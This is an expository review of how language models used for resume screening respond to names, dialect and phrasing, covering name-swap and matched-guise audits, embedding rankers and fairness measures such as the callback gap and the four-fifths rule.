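# Reducing socio-linguistic bias in resume screening with language models: methods and limits

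## How language models screen resumes and how bias is measured

Resume screening is the stage of hiring when an employer sorts written applications and decides whom to interview. Employers have long used keyword-matching software for this. Many now use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. Given a resume and a job advert, these models can return a score, a ranking or a paragraph of prose. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that roughly 90% of employers filter or rank applicants with AI tools of some kind. They suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without modifying them, though business secrecy prevents reliable figures.

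A name, a turn of phrase or a school club on a resume can correlate with race, sex, class or national origin without having any bearing on ability, and a model may still respond to it. Researchers have proposed quite different remedies, and the main question is whether a remedy that works for one detail, group or task also works for others. The answer depends partly on the model's task and on exactly what the researcher measured. A *screener* is any system that scores, ranks, compares or filters resumes for a job; unless stated otherwise, it runs on a language model.

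### Four ways of using a model

The method that needs the least computation turns each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The screener computes one embedding for the job advert and one for each resume, then ranks the resumes by their cosine similarity to the advert. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings pictured as arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated such a system with 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and counted the resumes most similar to each description as selected. Resumes from the same occupation as the description were more similar to it than resumes from other occupations, but the average difference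 was only 0.0437. With margins that narrow, small differences in the text, including the applicant's name, can move a resume up or down the list.

A screener can also judge each resume alone. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and gave them a job posting and a single candidate profile. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Other screeners return a number, which the employer compares with a cutoff. Either way, an applicant's result does not depend on who else has applied, and the model can approve everyone.

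In side-by-side comparison, the model receives two resumes and picks one. Castleman and colleagues let their models abstain when neither applicant was better, and also tested them without that option because many systems in use do not permit a tie. They randomised the order of the two resumes because a model that tends to pick the first one could otherwise appear to favour a group.

The size of the measured bias depends a good deal on which of these methods the researcher uses. Suppose that a model has a very slight bias towards one group's names. If it judges resumes one at a time, the bias may be too small to change any decisions. If it must choose between two otherwise identical resumes, the same bias may decide the choice every time. Ranking by similarity resembles the forced choice, because two resumes almost never get the same score and one has to come first. A preference of 90% in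 a forced choice and a difference of one percentage point in yes-or-no decisions might therefore come from the same underlying bias, and it would be a mistake to read the first as ninety times worse.

In the fourth use, the model writes a short summary of each applicant and a recruiter decides. The model makes no decision for researchers to count, so they have to compare the summaries or study the recruiters who read them. For example, the model may omit a promotion from one applicant's summary but include it for an otherwise identical applicant. This omission does harm only to the extent that the recruiter relies on the summary. Employers can also use these methods in sequence. Wilson and Caliskan treat ranking by embedding as a first pass that produces a pool of plausible applicants for a hiring professional to examine.

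### Markers and proxies

A *socio-linguistic marker* is a feature of language or self-description that correlates with a social group. The most obvious marker is a name. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) used fictitious resumes with names such as Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh, and most American readers will guess that the first woman is Black and the second is white. Dialect is another marker. An applicant who writes "I be closing the store on weekends" is using the habitual *be* of African American English to say that they do this regularly. Some linguists have also associated stylistic features such as hedging ("I think I could probably manage a team") with women's speech, though others dispute this. Listing Tagalog as a first language suggests a Filipino background, and listing polo as a hobby suggests wealth.

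To test whether a screener responds to a marker, researchers vary only that marker. A *name-swap audit* submits identical resumes that differ only in the applicant's name. A *matched-guise test* compares judgments of texts that have the same meaning but differ in dialect or style. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a matched-guise benchmark that uses interview answers instead of resumes. The researchers wrote a baseline answer to each question, added hedges without changing the information, checked every pair by hand, and had a model rate both versions and explain its ratings.

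Clubs and hobbies are harder to use as signals of group identity, because membership of any club may impress an employer. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, gave a tenth of their fictitious applicants an LGBTQ school club and another tenth a political or academic one, which let them separate the effect of sexual orientation from the effect of clubs in general. Bertrand and Mullainathan had considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation but decided against it because membership might convey more than race.

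Markers also differ in how relevant they are to the job. A name is never a qualification, but Spanish is one for a job in a bilingual call centre. Hedging is harder to classify because the interview benchmark itself has a category for verbal communication, and an employer could fairly argue that the interview is partly meant to judge phrasing. Castleman and colleagues formalize this distinction by sorting an applicant's attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones separately for each job, so the same attribute may be relevant to one job and irrelevant to another. The irrelevant attributes are the only ones that a screener clearly ought to ignore entirely.

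A marker is a *proxy* if a reader can still infer group membership from it after the explicit identifiers are removed. Home address, school and hobbies can all be proxies, so deleting the name from a resume may leave most of the information about race or class in place.

### What employers did without models

Economists used name-swap audits to test human employers long before anyone tested language models this way. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious resumes, each given a name at random. Resumes with White-associated names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, about 50% more often than equivalent resumes with Black-associated names, at 6.45%. They estimated that a White-associated name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials did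 not close the gap. The callback rate for White-associated names rose from 8.5% for weaker resumes to 10.8% for stronger ones, while the rate for Black-associated names rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment measured invitations to interview, not job offers, and covers only people with racially distinctive names.

Kline and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White-associated names and 23.0% of those with Black-associated names, a difference of 2.1 percentage points in the published article. Gao and colleagues, who modelled their audit on this experiment, give the difference as 1.6 points. The difference varied widely between companies, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for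 nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

These figures are a baseline for comparison, not a target. A model that favoured White-associated names by two points would be doing roughly what large American employers already did. Agreement with human recruiters is therefore poor evidence that a screener is fair, or even right.

### Three measures, and how they disagree

The *callback gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups of applicants advance. Gao and colleagues subtract the rate for Black-associated names from the rate for White-associated names, so a positive gap favours White applicants.

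The *four-fifths rule* uses a ratio instead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it is below 80% of the highest group's rate, although a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. The rule's official standing is therefore in some doubt, but researchers can compute the ratio either way.

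*Invariance under a swapped marker* concerns individual decisions rather than group rates. A screener is invariant to names if replacing only the name on a resume never changes the outcome.

The callback gap and the ratio of callback rates can rank screeners differently, as two invented examples show. If a screener advances 30% of one group and 24% of another, the gap is six points, nearly three times what Kline and colleagues found among large employers. But the ratio is exactly 0.80, and the four-fifths rule flags only ratios below that. If a more selective employer's screener advances 5% and 3%, the gap is only two points, but the ratio is 0.60 and the rule flags it. The field experiments also differ more in ratio than in gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates have a ratio of 0.67, which fails the rule, while those of Kline and colleagues have a ratio of 0.92, which passes. The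 gaps are only about a point apart, but the large companies contacted a much larger share of applicants in both groups, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

A screener can satisfy invariance and still show a disparity on the other two measures. For example, a screener might check only for five years of experience, which 40 of 100 applicants in one group have and 25 of 100 in another. Swapping the names on the resumes would change no decisions, but the callback gap would be 15 points and the ratio would be 0.63. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the job really needs five years of experience, and testing or changing names can't answer that question.

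Names can also affect individual decisions without producing an overall gap in callbacks. Suppose a screener receives 1,000 pairs of resumes that are identical except that one has a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name. It advances only the resume with the White-associated name in 50 pairs, only the one with the Black-associated name in another 50, and treats both alike in the remaining 900. The callback gap is zero and the ratio is 1, even though the outcome depended on the name in one pair out of ten. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern with sex. Across all the companies they studied, men and women had nearly the same contact rate because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

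The arithmetic behind this is simple. Call the number of pairs in which only the White-associated name advances *b*, the number in which only the Black-associated name advances *c*, and the total number of pairs *N*. Then

callback gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*

while the share of pairs that violate invariance is (*b* + *c*) / *N*. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, for instance, the oldest model had *b* = 953 and *c* = 443 out of 24,024 pairs, which gives a gap of 2.12 points and a violation in 5.8% of pairs. To decide whether a gap could be chance they used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that the model treated alike and computes

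χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A χ² value above about 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level. In the invented example of 1,000 pairs, *b* = 60 and *c* = 40 give a gap of two points and a χ² of 3.6, so chance could still explain the gap. With *b* = 20 and *c* = 0, the gap is again two points, but χ² is 18. The same gap can be noise in one model and a consistent preference in another, which is a good reason to ask for *b* and *c* whenever a study reports only the gap.

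The source of the resumes also affects what a gap between groups means. In a name-swap audit, the two groups have identical qualifications, so any systematic gap is an effect of the names. In an employer's own records, the groups may differ in experience, schooling and the jobs they applied for, so a gap combines these differences with the screener's response to markers. An audit can therefore isolate one cause while missing most of what happens to real applicants. Records capture more of what happens to them but don't separate the causes.

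None of the three measures assesses how well the screener identifies qualified applicants. One that rejected everybody would have no callback gap and would be perfectly invariant. Castleman and colleagues therefore also test for two kinds of validity. *Criterion validity* is how often a screener picks the better-qualified of two applicants. *Discriminant validity* is how often it treats equally qualified applicants as equal when only irrelevant details differ, which in their experiments means that it abstains from choosing. When the screener has to choose, they instead check whether each group wins about half of the comparisons between equally qualified applicants. A group's share can be above or below half, and a remedy can move it from one side to the other. *Over-correction* is a preference for a historically disadvantaged group among equally qualified applicants, and it violates invariance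 just as the original bias did.

### Where one can intervene

The remedies act at different points between the resume and the decision:

- The text. *Redaction* removes names and other identifying details before the model reads the resume.
- The instruction. An *anti-bias prompt* tells the model not to let demographic traits affect its decision.
- The word weights. A screener that matches resumes to adverts can give less weight to words that reveal a group and contribute little to the match.
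- The training. *Counterfactual fine-tuning* is further training that teaches a model to give the same score to two versions of a text that differ only in a marker.
- The activations. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) while reading. Researchers can look for the direction along which these numbers separate, say, Black-associated from White-associated names, and neutralise it while the model runs.
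- The decision procedure. An employer can let the screener declare a tie, move the cutoff, or leave the last word to a person.

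## Experiments that change only the applicant's name

Economists who audit human employers have to send each one several different resumes and compare averages, because an employer who received the same resume under two names would notice. With a language model, a researcher can submit the same resume under two names in separate sessions and compare the two decisions. Name-swap audits of models are therefore cheap, and large ones can detect very small effects. These audits have produced results that seem to contradict each other, sometimes for the same model.

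### A paired audit worked through

Gao and colleagues created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex. They differed only in their first and last names, which came from the lists that economists had used in the field experiments on human employers. For each yes-or-no decision, the researchers gave the model the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advert, followed by one candidate's profile. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero so that the same question should always get the same answer.

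The oldest model they tested was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023. Its callback gap of 2.12 points comes from the 1,396 pairs in which it advanced only one of the two candidates: the one with the White-associated name in 953 and the one with the Black-associated name in 443. If neither group had an advantage, each of these split decisions would be like a coin toss, and White-associated names would win about 698 of them, give or take 19 or so. They won 953, and McNemar's test gives

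χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

This is far above the 3.84 threshold for significance. The coin-toss comparison assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't quite, because four pairs share each advert. If a model responds to names more strongly for one job than for another, those four pairs carry less information than four unrelated ones would. To account for this, the researchers resampled whole adverts 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

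A very large χ² can accompany a small effect. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of candidates, including roughly 92% of those with White-associated names and 90% of those with Black-associated names. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.98, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The gap looks worse when counted in rejections, since the model rejected candidates with Black-associated names about a quarter more often. A screener that advances nine in ten applicants is also of little use to an employer, and the audit can't show how large the gap would be if the model had to be more selective.

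### A change of direction after 2023

Of the other thirteen models, which date from March 2024 to April 2026, nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing fourteen models at once.

The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no gap. The selected results below come from the published counts. Positive gaps mean the model favoured White-associated or male names, and the split-decisions column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the model advanced only one candidate.

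| Model | Release | Candidates advanced, race audit | Race gap (points) | Split decisions | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
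| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |

Most of these gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of roughly 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The column of split decisions shows that a model with a gap near zero can still often change its decision when only the name changes. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on race or sex, yet changing the name altered its decisions more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case. It advanced only 13% of candidates, and in a little under half of those cases it rejected an identical candidate with the other name. These rejections were split about equally between the two groups. They may have little to do with race, because any change of name might tip a borderline decision. Gao and colleagues had no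 pairs in which both names came from the same group, so their data cannot separate a response to race from a response to names in general.

The evidence for the claim about generations of models is also weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because only one model in the audit predates 2024, and one model can't represent a whole generation. Model size may matter as well as age. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-associated names, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant race gap.

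Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. In their account, early models reproduced the preferences in their training text, post-training then pushed later models too far the other way, and the most recent methods have brought some models close to neutral. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) also reports that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and Gaebler, Goel and colleagues offer the same explanation there. It is plausible, but neither team tested it. A direct test would run the same pairs through a model before and after post-training. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so the explanation requires that the methods changed, and it would help to know which change mattered.

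Gao and colleagues also report that the race and sex gaps are positively correlated across models, and take this as a sign of a common mechanism. The correlation in their published figures is about 0.3, but this depends on including GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the twelve later models, it is slightly below zero. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women and barely responded to race, while Llama-3.1-8B showed nearly the reverse pattern. If post-training is responsible, it does not seem to shift both preferences together.

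### Three accounts of GPT-3.5

The finding that GPT-3.5 favoured men was surprising because an earlier, larger experiment had found the opposite. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 fictitious resumes for twenty entry-level positions and had GPT-3.5 score each from 0 to 100. They assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, rather than submitting the same resume under two names. In a sample this large, the groups therefore had nearly the same qualifications on average.

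Women scored 0.45 points higher than men. White candidates scored only 0.07 points higher than Black candidates on average, because race had opposite effects for men and women. Compared with White men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, White women 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher. An audit that reported only the overall race gap would have missed nearly all of these differences.

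An average difference of a third of a point out of 100 can affect who advances, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five and a small difference in averages can come from a few resumes that move by five points. If about one resume in seventeen dropped by five points, the average would fall by 0.3. A five-point change decides the outcome for applicants near a cutoff. An and colleagues considered an employer who advances everyone scoring at least 80, about 35% of the sample. Black women were then 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than otherwise similar White men, White women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. These effects are about as large as the callback gaps in the later paired audit.

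The team then extended the experiment to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to their summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a full job description and a resume, and asked for a match score from 1 to 10. They used 400 job–resume pairs from forty occupational groups and made eighty versions of each by changing the name and the school. They found no clear sex or race bias in any of the GPT models they tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo. The oldest Llama model showed sex bias in about 60% of occupations and race bias in about 80%, while the later Llama models had results close to those of the GPT-4 models.

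Schools had more influence than names in most of the models. Iso and colleagues replaced the school on each resume with an Ivy League university, a historically Black college, a women's college or a lesser-known school. GPT-3.5-turbo gave graduates of women's colleges slightly lower scores than Ivy League graduates in male-dominated, balanced and female-dominated occupations. The share of occupations with a school effect rose from 20% in Llama 3 to 40% in Llama 3.1, so a newer version is not always less biased. But a school is a more ambiguous marker than a name. Some employers regard a Harvard degree as evidence of ability, and a model that scores it above one from Eastern Michigan may be responding to the school's prestige, the makeup of its student body or both.

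The GPT models may have name biases that Iso and colleagues did not detect. Their form of regression sets small effects to exactly zero, so it could easily miss a difference of a third of a point out of 100. The names they used were also poor signals of gender and ethnicity. The list of Mexican men's names includes Lucía Briseño Trejo, the list of Ghanaian men's names includes Joanna Ntiamoa, and there are Zulu and Twi names but no separate set of distinctively African American ones. The large biases of the oldest models also call for some caution, because several of those models could barely tell a matching resume from an unsuitable one, and nobody would have had reason to use them as screeners.

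### How much of the conflict is real

Some of the disagreement comes from the questions researchers asked. Gao and colleagues do not report their race gaps separately for men and women. Suppose a model favours Black women over White women by three points and White men over Black men by one. With equal numbers in each group, the overall gap is one point in favour of Black-associated names. The later models could therefore favour Black-associated names overall, as Gao and colleagues found, and still penalise Black men, as An and colleagues found. Publishing the gap for each combination of race and sex would settle this.

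The disagreement over whether GPT-3.5 favoured men or women is harder to explain. One team asked the model for a yes or no and got "yes" 91% of the time, while the other asked for a score. They also used different resumes and names, and possibly different releases of GPT-3.5. The amount of information about the job seems less likely to be the cause, since An and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiment with full job adverts. Neither team asked for both kinds of answer on the same resumes, so the cause remains unknown.

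Audits of the same model version can reach different conclusions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier resume-screening audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive sex and race bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. Calling a model biased or unbiased therefore makes little sense without specifying the task, the resumes and the names.

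Standardised effect sizes can make a small difference in scores look large. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared resumes with names against a version with no name, which shows whether a model penalises one group or rewards another. Some differences exceeded 2 when expressed as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. But a model that gives nearly the same score every time has almost no spread. If its scores within each group typically vary by only half a point, a drop of one point out of 100 gives a *d* of 2.

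Asking a model to choose between two names can give yet another result. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave small open models sentences with a blank, such as one about somebody's 45th birthday, and asked which of two names fitted better. They report that all the models leaned towards White-associated and female names, but in their own regression two of the five leaned slightly the other way on race. The order of the names mattered much more than race did. Depending on the model, the name listed first was between about 2.5 and 22 times as likely to be chosen as the second. These sentences have little to do with hiring, so the models' choices are poor evidence of how they would treat an applicant.

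The results for sex are more consistent than those for race. The three studies already mentioned found higher scores or more callbacks for women, and *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. Chat models released since 2024 thus tend to favour women slightly or to show no clear preference. There is fairly good evidence that these models no longer favour White-associated names overall, but it is much less clear whether Black men have benefited from this change.

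### Embedding rankers

The best-known result that points the other way comes from a different kind of system, embedding models. Wilson and Caliskan tested three, all built on Mistral-7B. They put a first name and the surname Williams at the top of each resume, selected the 10% of resumes most similar to each job description, and checked whether each group was equally represented. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White-associated names had a significant advantage in about 85% of the tests, male names in 51.9%, and female names in 11.1%. When they compared only Black men with White men, White men had the advantage in all 27.

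Much of this seems to depend on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White-associated names that appeared about five and a half times as often in a large collection of text as the Black-associated ones, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they repeated the tests with names about equally common, the result reversed, with Black-associated names favoured in 51.9% of tests and White-associated names in 22.2%.

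The first version is closer to what real applicants would experience, because White applicants in the United States tend to have names that are more common in text. The second is a better test of whether the models respond to race itself, but it is imperfect because the rarer White-associated names included Wilbert and Aileen, which may suggest an older applicant.

The 85% is also a count of significant tests, so it can't be compared with a callback gap of two points. How often a test comes out significant depends heavily on how much data goes into it. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, applied the same kind of test to four commercial embedding models. When they tested each job advert separately, the top resumes were unevenly distributed across groups in 3.66% of tests. When they pooled the adverts by occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%, although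 the rankings were the same.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes a more extreme example from an audit of embedding models that used biographies instead of swapped names. An initial analysis compared every man's biography with every woman's in the same profession, which produced up to 290 million similarities, and treated them all as independent. This made a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity appear overwhelmingly statistically significant. But each biography was in thousands of comparisons, so there was far less evidence than the test assumed. Yadav replaced the test with one that compared models across 28 professions.

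Seshadri and colleagues also tested name changes within the same group, a control that most name-swap audits lack. They first took the five resumes that ranked highest for an advert, changed the name on each to one from another race or sex, and checked whether it stayed in the top five. On average, 46% dropped out. When they instead used similarly common names from the same group, the resumes dropped out at a similar rate. Changes unrelated to names could be just as disruptive. For one model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five.

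This suggests that much, but not all, of what looks like demographic bias in a ranker is general instability. With Mistral's embedding model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of resumes from the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%. Instability alone should not produce such a difference. Cohere's model most often favoured White women, and Mistral's most often favoured White men, so an employer who switches supplier may unknowingly change which applicants are at a disadvantage.

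More recent audits of embedding models have tested markers other than names. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested eleven models, including one from the Qwen3 family, on pairs of freelancer profiles that differed only in gendered wording. In English, where this meant changing a few pronouns, profiles moved by less than half a position in the ranking on average. In French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives can also change, they often moved by a hundred positions or more. Most of these shifts were too far down the list for a recruiter to see, but some affected the top. With one widely used model in French, when at least one version of a profile reached the top ten, both versions did only 20% of the time. For the Qwen3 model, the figure was 83%. A screener that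 passes an audit in English may therefore fail the same audit in French.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, reported less worrying results for a ranker of the same general type in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability to 100 fictitious candidates for five jobs. The changes in score stayed within the limits they had set, although some ranking measures gave borderline warnings. One of those warnings was for the neutral version, which had no demographic signal, and this is another reason to measure ordinary instability first. Neither of these 2026 audits tested racially distinctive names, so the evidence on how embedding rankers respond to them comes mainly from models already available in 2024.

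### What a swapped name leaves out

A name can suggest age, class, religion or region as well as race and sex, and some names are rarer than others. These audits deliberately use distinctive names, so the results may not apply to the many Black applicants whose names most readers would not associate with any race.

A name swap also leaves the rest of the resume unchanged, so the audit can't detect a penalty for dialect or phrasing. A screener might give Lakisha and Emily identical scores and still mark down anyone who writes in African American English. The audit also misses penalties for proxies such as schools, addresses and clubs. When Seshadri and colleagues changed awards, clubs and volunteering to match the new name, a change from White to Black pushed about 16 percentage points more resumes out of the top group than changing the name alone. A change from Black to White added only about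 3 points. Real resumes usually contain several such markers, so an audit of names alone may understate their combined effect.

Finally, a callback gap depends on which resumes the researchers chose. If a name moves a candidate's score only slightly, it will change the decision only for candidates who were already close to the cutoff. An audit with many borderline resumes will therefore find a larger gap than one in which most candidates are clearly suitable or unsuitable, even if the model responds to names in the same way. Predicting the effect on an employer's actual applicants would require knowing how many of them are near the cutoff and how qualifications differ between groups, and fictitious pairs don't provide this information.

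## Experiments that change dialect or phrasing

A researcher can replace the name on a resume without touching anything else, but changing the dialect or phrasing means rewriting sentences throughout the text. The new version may also be clearer or more specific than the old one. Every experiment on dialect faces this problem. Most of them also use tweets or interview answers instead of resumes, so applying their results to resume screeners requires further argument.

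### From recorded voices to tweets

The matched-guise test comes from sociolinguistics. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, trace it to a 1960 experiment by Wallace Lambert and colleagues. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' traits. If one person makes both recordings, the speaker's voice can't explain a difference in the ratings. Abdullah and Orji also describe a 1999 experiment in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly White areas, the speaker got far fewer appointments in African American or Chicano English than in Standard American English.

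Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models:

1. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a Standard American English translation. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. They put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be".
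3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to particular next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. For each pair, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averaged over all pairs.

In symbols, the association between a word *x* and African American English is

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log [ *P*(*x* | African American text *i*) / *P*(*x* | Standard American text *i*) ]

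Suppose that a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the African American English version of a tweet and 0.2% after the other version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If the average of these logarithms across tweets is positive, the model links the word more strongly with African American English. The researchers never mention race, so they call any prejudice that appears *covert*. People who speak differently often also write about different things, so the researchers repeated the test with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. The results were similar overall.

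The twelve models ranged from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. Their strongest associations resembled the stereotypes Americans reported in 1930s surveys. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the top five adjectives for three of the model families.

For the employment test, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after African American English. The differences between occupations are more informative than this small average. Psychologist, professor and economist had some of the weakest associations with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest, along with jobs in music and entertainment. On a prestige scale from 1 to 9, occupations with an association 0.1 higher tended to be 0.78 points less prestigious. But the models predicted a stranger's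 occupation from a tweet, without a job advert, qualifications or work history, which is quite far from deciding whom to interview.

The tweets and their translations may also differ in more than dialect. People wrote the originals spontaneously, while paid annotators composed the translations, which could make the translations more polished. Hofmann and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text could explain the stereotypes. They also found that individual features, such as habitual *be* or *ain't*, were enough to produce a stereotype, and that texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

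### Size, human feedback and later models

Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether making models larger, a common way to improve them, also removed the prejudice. Larger models were better at predicting African American English text, but their covert stereotypes were stronger than those of smaller models. Their overt stereotypes, measured with the words "Black" and "White" instead of tweets, were weaker.

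The second was training with human feedback, in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgments of its answers. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had not had this training, with GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Each average covers only nine prompts, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. The comparison does show that developers can make a model's statements about Black people much more positive while leaving most of its dialect prejudice in place.

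One possible reason is the reward models that developers use in this training to predict which answers people will prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models often scored texts in African American Language lower than equivalent texts in White Mainstream English. The models also matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for the African American Language texts. Such a reward model would do little to help a developer remove dialect prejudice and might add to it, though the experiment did not test the effect in a finished screener.

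Dialect prejudice has also appeared in models newer than GPT-4. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits. GPT-5 Mini associated German dialects with "uneducated" almost as strongly as the measure allowed.

Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and measured the probability of adjectives that might describe a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. All ten models associated more negative adjectives with African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than with Standard American English, and the adjectives for Pidgin were generally the most negative. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than Standard American English when the models were screening tenants, but worse when they were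 choosing neighbours or roommates. Both Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality, so the difference between them points to a separate influence from the variety's prestige.

This matters for hiring because a Nigerian applicant is much more likely to write a resume in the standard variety than in Pidgin. The standard variety had an advantage in tenant screening, which is the closest of the three situations to an employer's decision. However, a model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may not represent how Nigerians write, although two native speakers checked them. The experiment also involved no job applicants.

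### Rating two dialects side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for a different purpose. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to score each tweet from 1 to 5 on six pairs of opposed traits, such as politeness and rudeness or articulation and incoherence. The models first rated each tweet alone, then rated both versions together and could give them the same score.

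The researchers summarised the differences with a version of Cohen's *d* for paired scores, which divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

When the models rated tweets one at a time, all three favoured Standard American English on nearly every trait, but many of the differences were small. For Llama, *d* was below 0.5 on three-quarters of the traits. Articulation had one of the largest gaps, between 0.59 and 0.69 depending on the model, and determination had the smallest. Rating the tweets side by side widened most of the gaps. DeepSeek's grew most, with an average increase in *d* of about 52%. However, side-by-side rating did not consistently widen the gaps in the other Llama models tested.

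Comparing resumes may draw attention to wording that would hardly matter in a single text, so an employer who switches from scoring resumes individually to comparing them could increase dialect bias without changing the model. Comparison also introduces other distortions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and a preference for one position in the order had effects as large as the demographic ones.

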